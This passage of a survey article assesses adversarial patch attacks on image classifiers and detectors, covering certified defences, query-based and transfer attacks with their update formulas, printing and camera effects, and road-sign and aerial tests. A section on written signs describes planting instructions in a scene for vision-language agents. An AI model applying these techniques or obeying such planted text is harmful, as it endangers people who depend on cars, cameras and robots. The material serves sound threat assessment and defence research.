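| Accuracy on patched pictures, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy on patched pictures, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier provably gets right, whichever permitted patch is applied. The last two rows come from a single attack, which optimized a patch for each picture against the undefended model. An attacker who targeted the defence itself might push the 85.7% down, but not below 60.0%. With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy, because the masks caused more errors than the patches they removed.

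### What the guarantee assumes

Saxena and colleagues' certificate covers only patches up to its stated size of 20 by 20 pixels. If a 30-inch sign filled the picture, a patch that size would be about 4.7 inches wide. The smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues tested on road signs was 10 inches wide, with more than four times the area, so the certificate does not cover it.

A defender can plan for a larger patch, but this requires larger masks, which hide more of the picture. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a vision transformer. It certified 66.4% of pictures against a patch covering 1% of the area, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. With a patch 130 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, about a third of the area, certified accuracy fell almost to zero. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025)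 reports that the certified accuracy of two other methods fell to zero with a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, nearly a fifth of the picture.

Lyu and colleagues claim better figures for their method, including 75.5% for the 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Their proofs show that enough masks (six in the main tests) cover each possible patch, but not that the vote among the masked pictures then gives the correct label. Their rule looks for a label with exactly six votes. If an attacker let one of the other masked pictures keep the correct label, that label would get seven votes, and the rule could then fall back on a wrong majority.

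The number of patches matters too. If two patches are far apart, no single mask covers both, so every copy in step 1 still contains at least one of them and the proof fails. The defender can repair the proof by treating every pair of masks as one, but then has to check pictures with up to four masks on them, in 66,711 combinations instead of 666. Four of Saxena and colleagues' masks can hide 35% of a sign. The gap for multiple patches is serious because Eykholt's group fooled a classifier with several separate stickers on one stop sign.

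Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test pictures, whose correct labels the defender knows. A car's camera may receive a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) tested PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, on patched pictures and found that it could certify almost none. PatchCleanser might still return the correct answer for such a picture, but the car couldn't tell whether the picture was one of the protected cases.

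### What early defence costs

The economic objection applies to defenders as well as attackers, because defending against an unlikely attack uses money that could go toward reducing ordinary errors and can also make the system less accurate. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and Saxena and colleagues' results show how large it can be. Out of 2,000 clean signs, the normally trained classifier misread about 16 without any defence, while the classifier trained with masks misread about 126 with the defence running. The defence also has to run the classifier at least 36 times per picture, or 1,080 times a second for one sign in ordinary video.

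In return, the defence raised accuracy on patched signs from 76.6% to 85.7%. If $r$ is the share of signs that carry a patch, the two systems make equally many errors when

$$99.2(1-r) + 76.6r = 93.7(1-r) + 85.7r,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 38%. No road has patches on 38% of its signs. Even if every patch fooled the undefended classifier and the defended one managed only its guaranteed 60%, the defence would pay off only when more than about 8% of signs had patches.

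Supporters of early defence can reply that an average counts every misread sign equally, whereas an attacker chooses the sign. One patch at a dangerous junction could mislead every passing car with the same model until somebody removed it, while 110 extra errors on ordinary signs might do less harm if the car could correct them with a map or a second look. Nobody has measured this for a whole vehicle with and without the defence. The loss of accuracy also varies. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser lowered the accuracy of Lyu and colleagues' transformer on clean pictures from 84.8% to between 83.8% and 84.1%, though it still required extra computation.

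Some precautions are useful even if no one ever attacks the system. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which would also help a car that meets a fallen or dirty sign. When Saxena and colleagues trained their classifier with masks but left out the masking defence at run time, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on clean signs and rose by 4.1 on patched ones, with no extra computation on the road. A system could also just warn of a possible patch, so that the car can slow down or a guard can look. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies certified versions of this idea and reports that the certified accuracy of one of them dropped significantly as the patch grew.

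The case for full certification is weaker while $q$ is so uncertain and the guarantees cover only one small patch. Even if the guarantees improve, companies may not adopt certification voluntarily. NIST points to the example of formal verification, which mathematically proves that a system meets its specification. Engineers in avionics and cryptography have long used it, but its cost has mostly limited it to cases where regulations require it.

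## How much an attacker must know about the model

Most published success rates for adversarial patches assume that the attacker has the model's weights, but someone who walks past a security camera in a patterned jumper usually knows nothing about the software behind it. An attacker without the weights has to design the patch using a similar model or the product's outputs, or use a pattern that somebody else designed. The chance of success varies a great deal between these methods.

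### Full weights

The gradient search that produced the toaster sticker is a white-box method, meaning it needs the model's weights. An attacker might download them if the product uses a public model, get them from an insider, or copy them from a device. Companies seldom publish the models in their products, so *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers white-box patches less practical against real systems.

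Attacks often succeed when the attacker makes a separate patch for each picture. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a study of attacks that change only a small part of an image, tested such patches on 500 ImageNet pictures and two standard classifiers, VGG and ResNet. Patches covering 0.8% or 3.2% of the picture succeeded between 82.2% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the classifier and on whether any wrong answer counted or only a chosen one.

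Making one patch for many pictures is harder, even with the weights. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes universal patches that attack image encoders through infrared pictures. These encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for another model to use. Against the encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, the patches succeeded 94.33% to 100% of the time, depending on the pictures used to make them. Against a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, the same method succeeded only 26.67% to 80.45% of the time. An attacker can use the weights to work out how to improve a patch, but a good patch may not exist at the permitted size.

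### A surrogate model

An attacker can optimize a patch against a surrogate model without any contact with the target, but the surrogate must be a good stand-in for the target. Chen and colleagues point out that building one takes a large set of training images, and that the patch still may not work.

A patch optimized on one model can fail almost completely on another. *Sparse-RS* optimized universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels against ResNet and then pasted them at random positions in pictures for VGG. VGG gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 3.3% of the time with one optimizer and 1.3% with another. The test was hard on the attacker because it used a single surrogate model, whereas Brown and colleagues had used four, and because only one label out of 1,000 counted as a success.

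The test was generous to the attacker in another respect, because both networks had learned from ImageNet. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses the term "gray box" for a transfer test in which the surrogate and the targets share a training dataset. An outsider attacking a model trained on a company's private images wouldn't have this advantage.

A patch optimized against one detector can transfer unevenly to others. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) optimized patches against YOLOv3 while a projector cast them onto four objects. They then tested the finished patches on four other detectors. The table shows how far each detector's confidence in the object fell.

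| Object | YOLOv3 (used to make the patch) | YOLOv11 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plant | 71.0% | 100% | 19.3% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Car, 33 cm long | 84.3% | no result | 17.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Stop sign, 30 cm wide | 100% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup | 84.1% | 100% | 24.9% | 3.9% | 21.5% |

YOLOv11 didn't detect the car even without a patch. On the other three objects its confidence fell by 77% on average, close to the 85% for YOLOv3, which belongs to the same family. Confidence fell by only 5% to 15% on average for the three unrelated detectors. The stop sign patch, which hid the sign from YOLOv3 completely, had no effect on any of those three.

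Another attack was more successful. When Biton and colleagues optimized natural-looking patches against Faster R-CNN, confidence fell by an average of 64% on that detector and 49% on the others. Some patches worked better on a detector they weren't made for. The stop sign patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence by 14.9% and SSD's by 100%. These averages are rough because they cover only four small objects per attack. The detector may also still find the object after its confidence falls, since a score that drops from 0.95 to 0.65 may remain above the detection threshold. For an attacker with one chance and no way to test, the variation in results matters more than the average.

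### Queries that return scores

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target and read its confidence scores can estimate by trial what the weights would have shown directly. The program makes $M$ copies of the patch $p$, adds a different random noise pattern $\epsilon_i$ to each, and submits them all. It records a reward $r_i$ for each copy, such as how far the object's score fell, and moves the patch towards the noise that helped:

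$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(p + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\epsilon_i\right)$$

The step length is $\eta$. Each step requires $M$ queries and gives only a noisy estimate, whereas a single backward pass through a known network gives the exact effect of every colour value.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* combines this method with a search for the patch's best position and size. Its attack, PatchBandit, starts with a small patch, favours positions similar to those that worked earlier, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attempt counts as a success if the score of the main object falls by at least 0.25 and ends below 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of pictures against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the picture for YOLOv5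 and YOLOS, but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

The paper gives two medians for the number of queries on YOLOv5, 1,079 and 49. The two are consistent if 49 is the number of optimization steps, with 22 queries per step and one more at the start ($49 \times 22 + 1 = 1{,}079$). The two figures for Faster R-CNN, 177 and 8, fit the same rule. The paper uses the smaller number to claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack, which used 110,000. With 1,079 queries, the ratio is about a hundred. The comparison is also uneven because the earlier attack made one patch for many pictures, while PatchBandit makes a new patch for each.

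A universal patch takes far more queries because the program has to try each version on many pictures. In *Sparse-RS*, the search starts from randomly coloured squares, changes one small area at a time and keeps the change if the average result on 30 pictures improves. It switches to new pictures and positions every 10,000 queries. After 100,000 queries, enough to try about 3,300 versions, the patches made VGG give the chosen wrong answer 70.8% of the time. Two variants of the search reached 63.9% and 72.9%. Patches made with the surrogate had succeeded 3.3% of the time on the same task, so access to the scores made the attack much more effective.

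The study also shows how much worse an attacker does with the model's scores instead of its weights. The next table covers patches made for a single image, with a limit of 10,000 queries for the smaller patch and 50,000 for the larger one.

| Patch and goal | Classifier | With the weights | With scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels, any wrong answer | VGG | 98.3% | 87.8% |
| 20 × 20 pixels, any wrong answer | ResNet | 82.2% | 79.5% |
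| 40 × 40 pixels, a chosen wrong answer | VGG | 99.4% | 72.7% |
| 40 × 40 pixels, a chosen wrong answer | ResNet | 94.8% | 55.6% |

The gap is small when the attacker will accept any error, and half of the pictures needed fewer than about 440 queries. When the attacker wants a particular answer, the gap grows to between 27 and 39 percentage points, and the median number of queries rises into the tens of thousands. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries. *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks detectors for aerial and satellite images, notes that query-based patch methods typically require many queries.

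### Queries that return only a label

Many products report a decision but no score. For example, a door opens or stays shut, or a display shows a speed limit. An attacker therefore can't tell when a change to the patch almost works.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting a rectangular patch out of an ordinary picture that the target model already gives the desired label. Their program pastes the patch into the picture under attack and searches for the smallest rectangle that still changes the model's answer. It has to find only four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. The resulting patch works on one picture, so it suits an attacker who uploads an image file better than one who uses a sticker.

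Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, wanted one patch for many pictures. They allowed the attacker 100 pictures, 50,000 queries and a patch covering less than 5% of the image. Their attack, HardBeat, adds a random noise pattern $h_b$ to the patch and records $a_b = 1$ if the model gives the chosen label and $a_b = -1$ if it doesn't. After $B$ attempts on a picture, it moves the patch in the direction

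$$d = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(a_b - \bar{a}\right)h_b$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average answer. Suppose that one noise pattern out of four works. The average answer is $-0.5$, so the successful pattern gets a weight of $1.5$ and the other three get $-0.5$ each. The patch moves towards what worked and away from what didn't. If none of the patterns works, the program can only move away from all of them, which is poor guidance. HardBeat also gives less weight to pictures that the patch already fools, and it sometimes returns to an earlier patch or tries a point between two good ones.

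HardBeat was tested on small pictures, with patches designed to make a classifier mistake one class for one other class, such as frogs for dogs. Across 90 such pairs on one CIFAR-10 classifier, the patch succeeded more than 90% of the time for 7 pairs, more than half the time for 25, and 10% of the time or less for 30. For frogs and dogs, the success rate reached 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000. Results on German road signs were similar with half the queries. Out of 200 randomly chosen pairs, the success rate passed 90% for 20 on one classifier and 8 on another.

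Tao and colleagues argue that a few successful pairs are still serious, just as a few vulnerabilities in a program are. This holds for an attacker who can choose which class to attack, but not for one who needs a stop sign to disappear. The patches were also only 7 by 7 pixels in pictures of 32 by 32, so the attack had to set just 147 colour values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500, and a search with yes-or-no answers would probably need many more queries to set them.

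In the same study, the researchers uploaded pictures of house numbers to two commercial platforms, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, and had each platform train a classifier on them. They then attacked the two classifiers with 240 queries and ten pictures, and the patches succeeded 74% of the time on average on each platform. No product used these classifiers, and only the researchers could reach them. The averages also cover just ten pairs of digits per platform. On a house-number classifier that the researchers trained themselves, 50,000 queries gave a success rate above 50% for only 34 of 90 pairs. This probably means that either the ten pairs were easy ones or the platforms' classifiers were easier to fool.

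### No access to the model

An attacker who can't query the target and has no surrogate can still print a published pattern or a generated picture of the kind that Xing and colleagues tested, or stick an ordinary picture onto the object. According to Chen and colleagues, single-colour patches usually have a very low success rate, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

In a control test, Kazoom and colleagues trained one set of patches only to look like a normal image, not to fool the model. The model was wrong on 35.54% to 42.26% of the patched pictures, depending on where the patch went, and on 22.1% of the clean ones, so the patches seem to have added between 13 and 20 percentage points. Part of any patch's effect comes from covering something, which requires no knowledge of the model. Without such a control, the whole effect would be attributed to the optimizer.

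### Querying through a physical camera

For each query, an attacker has to change the scene in front of the camera, wait for the image and find out the system's decision. The next table converts the published query counts into time, assuming nonstop queries at one per second for a projector or screen and one per minute for printed sheets.

| Attack | Queries | At one per second | At one per minute |
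|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat on Azure and Clarifai | 240 | 4 minutes | 4 hours |
| PatchBandit on YOLOv5, for one picture (median) | 1,079 | 18 minutes | 18 hours |
| HardBeat at its full budget | 50,000 | 14 hours | 35 days |
| Universal patch in *Sparse-RS* | 100,000 | 28 hours | 69 days |
| Earlier universal patch for a detector | 110,000 | 31 hours | 76 days |

A patient attacker with a screen could make 50,000 queries over a weekend, so time alone doesn't rule these attacks out. Seeing the model's outputs is harder. A driver can read a car's sign display, and the owner of a home camera may get an alert when it detects a person, but someone without access to a shop or police system normally sees no output. Anyone who tests patterns in front of the real camera also has to do it in view of the people who run it.

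An attacker who buys the same product can experiment at home. This is probably the most realistic form of query attack, but it works only if the product is on open sale and the purchased copy runs the same model as the target.

The answers are also noisier than those in the digital tests. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds in a laboratory with constant lighting, and on average 78% of the pixels differed between one photograph and the next. If one version of a patch fools the camera in 50% of views and another in 55%, the standard error of the difference after $n$ views of each is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The attacker needs about 800 views of each version before the difference is twice its standard error, so one comparison takes about 1,600 queries. A digital attacker avoids many of these queries by trying both versions on the same pictures.

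The projector experiment shows that it is possible to optimize a pattern through a camera under favourable conditions. The projector casts a pattern onto the object, a camera photographs it, and the program updates the pattern and repeats. Outdoors, this cut YOLOv4's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to zero and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. But the researchers used their own camera and ran public detectors on its pictures, so they did not query a product. The method also needs a clear line of sight and fails on moving objects because the projector can't follow them.

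A company could try to detect attackers by watching for long runs of similar queries. Tao and colleagues tested a published defence that does this, and it flagged only 0.2% of HardBeat's queries, partly because the team had added random noise to the pictures. This kind of check would probably also do little against someone holding patterns up to a camera, because photographs of a real scene already differ from one another.

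### Worst cases and forecasts

Someone with the weights can run any query attack on a private copy, so extra knowledge can never lower the best success rate that an attacker could achieve. A white-box test gives only a lower limit on that rate, because it measures what one particular optimizer found, which may be below the highest rate possible. *Sparse-RS* provides an example with scattered pixels instead of patches. A random search that used only the models' scores caused errors on 92.8% and 88.8% of pictures on two classifiers, while the best white-box method in the comparison managed 89.6% and 87.2%.

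A forecast answers a different question, because it depends on how many attackers have each kind of access. If $\Pr(k)$ is the share of attackers with access $k$ and $s_k$ is their success rate, the expected success rate is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k \Pr(k)\, s_k$$

Suppose that 5% of attackers have the weights and succeed 95% of the time, 15% can make 100,000 scored queries and succeed 70% of the time, and 80% have only a surrogate model and succeed 3% of the time. The last two success rates are close to those for universal patches in *Sparse-RS*, and the other numbers are invented. The expected success rate across all attackers is about 18%, so using the 95% white-box rate as a forecast would overestimate it by a factor of about five.

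Papers blur this distinction in several ways. For example, Kazoom and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the label is doubtful because their program needs either the victim's weights or queries from which to estimate the gradient. The paper gives no query count, and it ranks the attack, at 99.83%, in the same table as white-box methods.

Biton and colleagues list a line of sight, a projector and a camera among the attacker's requirements. They leave out access to the detector, although one of the two attacks they adapted, DPatch, is a white-box method and requires it. Tao and colleagues cite their 74% result on "two online commercial services" as evidence of the problem's severity, but the classifiers on those services were their own. Both papers make the attacker look more capable than the tests established, though two examples don't show how common this is.

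### Public detectors and encoders inside products

Training a vision model from nothing is expensive, so a company may start with a public one. Suppose that a product consists of a public encoder $e$ and a private final stage $g$, so that its answer to a picture $x$ is $g(e(x))$. The attacker doesn't know $g$, but can look for a patch that pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value:

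$$\hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\; \underset{x,\,l,\,t}{\mathbb{E}}\; \left\| e(A(p,x,l,t)) - e(x) \right\|_2$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is again the picture with the patch in it. The private stage then receives corrupted numbers. The attack may not produce the specific error the attacker wants, but it requires no queries.

CLIP is the obvious model to attack when the target model is unknown, because many other systems use its encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) cites this wide use as the reason for studying CLIP and claims to have found universal perturbations that transfer across datasets, models and tasks at once. This result is evidence that encoders of this type share weaknesses, but a perturbation added to an image file is more likely to reach the model intact than a printed pattern is.

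*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* reports a more direct test, in which each patch was made on one encoder and tried unchanged on four from the CLIP family (OpenAI's, OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP). Patches made on OpenAI's encoder succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder, but their average success rates across the encoders tested were between 31.24% and 50.93%. If this average includes OpenAI's own encoder, the rate on the other three was about 10% to 35%. Patches made on Meta-CLIP averaged between 12.74% and 28.01%.

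A product that uses exactly the same encoder as the attacker is therefore nearly as vulnerable as one whose weights are public, while a product that uses a related encoder is much safer. Many products would fall in between, because companies often continue training a public model on their own pictures. The networks in *Vision transformers* had this extra training. Two were versions of the same Google network with different earlier training, and the attack succeeded 40.04% of the time on one and 66.40% on the other. Knowing the general design of a product's encoder is evidently not enough to predict how often an attack will succeed.

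An outsider may not know which encoder a product contains. Only a few are popular, though, and making a patch for each would take little effort compared with sending 100,000 queries. The attacker would still need some way to find out which patch worked.

### What a seized camera gives away

Anyone willing to steal a camera can take one from a public place. In 2026 a hacking group called stegan0gram took apart a camera made by Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence-plate readers to police. Jalopnik's *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work*, which summarizes reporting by Wired and 404 Media, reports that the group copied nearly all the stored data. An encryption key stored in an unencrypted part of the memory unlocked records of more than 50,000 vehicles and over 1.5 million images.

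The camera detected people, bicycles, vehicles and licence plates. As far as the group could tell, it did not read the plates or identify a car's make, model or colour. Those steps probably happen on Flock's servers. Jalopnik doesn't mention whether the group recovered the detector's weights.

Even if it had, the weights would help only with the steps the camera performs. An attacker could study how the device finds a plate, but the software that reads the plate would remain a black box on a server. The company could also replace the server's model at any time without touching the cameras. Products that must react immediately, such as cars, have less freedom to run their models on a server, so taking one apart may reveal more. The Flock account is second-hand and covers a single camera, but it shows that an attacker can have the hardware without having the weights of the whole system.

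The group also found that the camera had logged bumper stickers, licence-plate frames and other graphics, probably because it mistook them for plates, even though nobody had optimized the stickers to fool it.

### Written signs

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and respond in words. A robot or software agent may rely on such a model to describe a scene and choose its next action. These models can read text in a picture, so an attacker could try writing a false label or an instruction on a sheet of paper. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, a surrogate model or an optimizer, but does need to know that the system reads text and roughly what task it is doing.

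A written sign isn't strictly an adversarial patch, because no program optimized its pattern. It is the kind of simpler method that Gilmer and colleagues expected attackers to prefer. Someone making a patch needs to know how a network responds to colours and edges, while someone writing a sign needs to know whether the system treats words in the scene as mere objects, as information or as commands. The attacker can test this by trying sentences on any public vision-language model, without the thousands of queries that a pixel search requires.

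The success rates for optimized patches don't indicate how well a sign with written instructions would work. A patch that corrupts CLIP's output exploits an error in recognition, while a written sign may succeed because the model read every word correctly. A larger encoder or more training pictures might therefore leave the weakness in place, and the fix would have to be in the part of the system that determines which text it follows. Anyone walking past can also read the sign, a drawback that most patches don't have.

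## Whether a printed patch still works in front of a camera

A camera can pick up a large written word from across a road in most kinds of light. But an optimized patch may depend on exact colours and small details, which the printer, the light and the camera all change before the picture reaches the model. Even an attacker who has the model's weights controls only the file that goes to the printer. When Biton and colleagues applied patches digitally, the average confidence of their object detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.66. When they printed the patches as stickers, it fell only to 0.90.

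### From the printer to the model's input

In simplified form, the patch $p$ reaches the model as

$$p' = S\Big(B\big(\alpha\, W(C(p)) + \beta\big)\Big)$$

- $C$ replaces the colours in the file with those the printer can produce.
- $W$ shrinks and tilts the patch to match its distance and angle.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the contrast and brightness that the lighting gives it.
- $B$ averages detail finer than a pixel and smears the picture if anything moves.
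- $S$ is the camera's own processing.

An attacker who can write a formula for each step from printing to camera capture can optimize the patch through all of them at once. The usual method is expectation over transformation, which averages over random variations. The main difficulty is making the formulas accurate.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a file can store. The usual remedy is a non-printability score like the one in Eykholt's method. A common version, given in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), penalizes each pixel by its squared distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. The list is often generic, so Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured a real printer in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the average vividness fell by 46%.

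They then optimized patches with identical settings, restricting some to the measured colours and others to an idealized set. The measured colours were duller but did not consistently weaken the attack. Over three runs of each kind, patches in these colours did better on three of the six models in one group and worse on some other models. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, handles colour in a similar way, by training a small network on a printed and photographed colour board to predict how each colour will come out.

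A patch designed without allowing for colour errors in printing can become much less effective, especially if its pattern is subdued. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated printing errors of up to 20%. They reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch from 89.4% to 83.3%, and that of a heavily dimmed one from 74.2% to 27.3%.

Angle is easier to model, because the geometry of a flat surface is exact. Distance has a simple formula too. If $s$ is the width of the patch and $d$ its distance from the camera, its width in pixels is

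$$s_{px} = \frac{f\,s}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, about 700 for a wide-angle camera with images 1,280 pixels wide. A patch 60 cm wide is therefore about 84 pixels wide at 5 metres and 35 at 12 metres. Attackers allow for this by resizing the patch at random during optimization, or by smoothing away detail that the camera won't record.

Motion blur occurs because the sensor collects light for a short time $\tau$ while the car moves. For a sign at distance $d$ ahead and $X$ to the side of a car travelling at speed $v$, the smear is roughly $fXv\tau/d^2$ pixels. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a speed of 50 kilometres per hour and a sign 2.5 metres to the side, the smear is about 2 pixels at 12 metres and 10 pixels at 5 metres. Daylight exposures are often much shorter, so blur is mainly a problem at dusk and at close range. Attackers can simulate it by blurring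 the image during optimization, as Zhu's group did for TPatch.

The camera's own processing, which turns the sensor's raw measurements into a picture, is the least transparent step. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that the hardware is proprietary, that users don't know how it behaves, and that an optimizer can't work backwards through it. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) gets round this by training a model to imitate the lens and the processing, which an optimizer can work backwards through. The attack can also exploit small differences between cameras to target one type. Xu's group, with printed images, and Biton and colleagues, with a projector, avoid the problem by using photographs from the real camera during optimization.

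### Patches seen from the air

The most discouraging result for attackers comes from the desert Jeep test summarized in RAND's report for the Department of Defense. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the technical account in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained only on everyday photographs and the others trained further on satellite pictures, photographs from aircraft or images from a low-flying drone. For each version, they optimized patches of 160 by 160 and 320 by 320 pixels, with full access to the weights.

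Most patches worked when pasted into test images. On the detector trained with drone images, the smaller patch lowered average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, while a patch of random colours left it at 0.71. Average recall, which measures the share of real objects the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The patch therefore worked mainly by producing many false detections.

The largest printed patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and the drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. RAND's report mentions some confusion at about 100 feet, so the two accounts of the test don't entirely agree.

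To rule out a mistake, they photographed the printed patches up close with phones, and the detector reported many false objects inside them. Digital patches pasted into the desert footage also worked. The likely cause of the failure was therefore filming the printed patches from a distance, and they mainly suspected the change in scale. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely.

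The distance formula supports their suspicion. With a similarly wide lens, a 1.2-metre patch seen from 122 metres would be only about 11 pixels wide in their video, far fewer than the 160 or 320 they had optimized it for. They used random resizing for only one patch, and the range, from half to twice its original size, would not have covered so large a change.

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated", which is fair for patches of this size at this height. They also wrote that current attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one attack method and one vehicle, using detectors not optimized for the test conditions.

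A later test, filmed closer to the ground, was more successful. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars, then optimized patches against it with full access to its weights. They printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof and long strips to lay around the car, then filmed a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from about 60 metres.

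| Place and patch | Detector's confidence, as a share of its level without a patch |
|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 20% to 34% |
| Side street, around the car | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, on the roof, in shade | 21% |
| Car park, on the roof, in sunlight | 51% and 75% |

The abstract gives only the results for the roof patch on the side street, which makes the attack look more reliable than it was. The strips reduced confidence more than the roof patch did in digital tests, but less outdoors. Part of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital test, a roof patch of random colours cut confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the optimized one.

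Shrestha and colleagues compared each optimized decal with a plain printed design of the same size in a simulated city. They placed the 2-metre decals on the roofs of three vehicles, seen from heights of 19 to 63 metres. For four object detectors, the failure rate with the optimized decal was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than with the plain one. Some models that label every pixel were much more vulnerable. DeepLabv3 missed the vehicle in 67% to 77% of cases with the optimized decals and in 17% with the plain one.

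They also stuck scaled-down printed decals on die-cast model cars and photographed them from proportionally closer, which keeps the width in pixels the same. None of the decals succeeded, but the sample was so small that this rules out only success rates above 13.3%, so it is consistent with the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted.

### Changing one condition at a time

Outdoor tests change distance, light and angle together, so it is hard to tell which one made a patch fail. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) varied them separately in a room with objects such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. Their main patch was meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything, wherever the patch was in the scene. They printed it on ordinary paper, then made matching changes digitally for comparison.

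| Condition | Printed patch | Digital version |
|---|---|---|
| Size, from about 10% to 30% of the picture's width | Larger patches worked better | Same pattern, stronger effect |
| Tilt away from the camera | Worked up to about 40 degrees | Same limit, stronger effect |
| Rotation within the picture | Failed beyond about 20 degrees | Same limit, stronger effect |
| Brightness | Failed when the picture was overexposed | Worked at every level |
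| Coloured light | Failed under roughly blue to magenta light | Weakened slightly in a different range |

The patch also stopped hiding the tennis racket once it was digitally moved about 400 pixels away.

The printed and digital patches responded similarly to changes in geometry but differently to changes in light. The gap was widest under a coloured lamp, where YOLOv3's average precision was 0.40, compared with 0.14 in the digital imitation, a difference of about 64%. A small network trained on 23 photographs set the colour changes for the imitation, so some of the gap may reflect a poor imitation. Schack and colleagues also fixed the camera's exposure to produce overexposed pictures. A camera with automatic exposure would correct for some of this, though probably not for low sun on a white sign.

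A second kind of patch overlaps the object it is meant to hide. A 7-centimetre patch of this kind reduced YOLOv5's confidence in the cup and the bottle to zero, but its confidence in a potted plant fell only from 0.81 to 0.51. An 11-centimetre patch cut confidence in the racket from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting that patch by 30 degrees around one axis raised confidence back to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other.

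They did not test motion, but in a digital test they gradually removed fine detail from the whole picture. Once enough was gone, the detector performed equally well with and without the patch. Blur or a poor lens could therefore disable a patch while leaving the detector able to recognize ordinary objects.

### What the road-sign benchmark changed

Tests in a single room are weak evidence about roads, where the light differs from one sign to the next. Hingun and colleagues built a benchmark from street photographs that includes this variation, and the smallest patch succeeded about half as often on it as in the usual pasted test. A high success rate on one type of sign in the pasted test also did not predict a high rate on the same type in the street photographs.

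Hingun and colleagues' lighting model explains why some of the loss in a patch's effectiveness is hard to avoid. For each sign, the software compares the range of brightness in the photograph with that in a clean picture to calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a sign in shadow has an $\alpha$ of 0.3, the difference between black and white on the patch shrinks to 30% of the original. The attacker can include this in the optimization, but can't choose colours with more contrast than black and white. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes and noise to the optimization, the patches hardly improved. Faster R-CNN missed or misnamed 15.4% of signs without the additions and 15.4% to 16.1% with them.

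The benchmark lowered the estimates for small patches much more than for large ones. In the main version, with 100 types of sign, two 10-by-20-inch patches raised the share of missed signs from 4.3% to 50.0% for Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 72.8% for YOLOF, and from 14.1% to 62.8% for DINO.

Hingun and colleagues also retrained the detectors on signs with patches. Faster R-CNN then missed 3.8% of signs with the smallest patch, compared with 3.1% without one. They suggested that this well-known defence may be enough against real patches. But the retrained YOLOF still missed 57.7% of signs with two large patches, and they called for more research before anyone relies on the result.

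### Which limits better engineering can remove

Random noise did little to improve the patches on road signs, but distortions measured on the actual camera can help a great deal. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) describes a printed patch that stays harmless until someone shines a laser into a car's camera. Most car cameras read their sensors row by row, so a rapidly pulsing laser appears as a coloured stripe across the picture. The patch fools the model only when it lies under the stripe.

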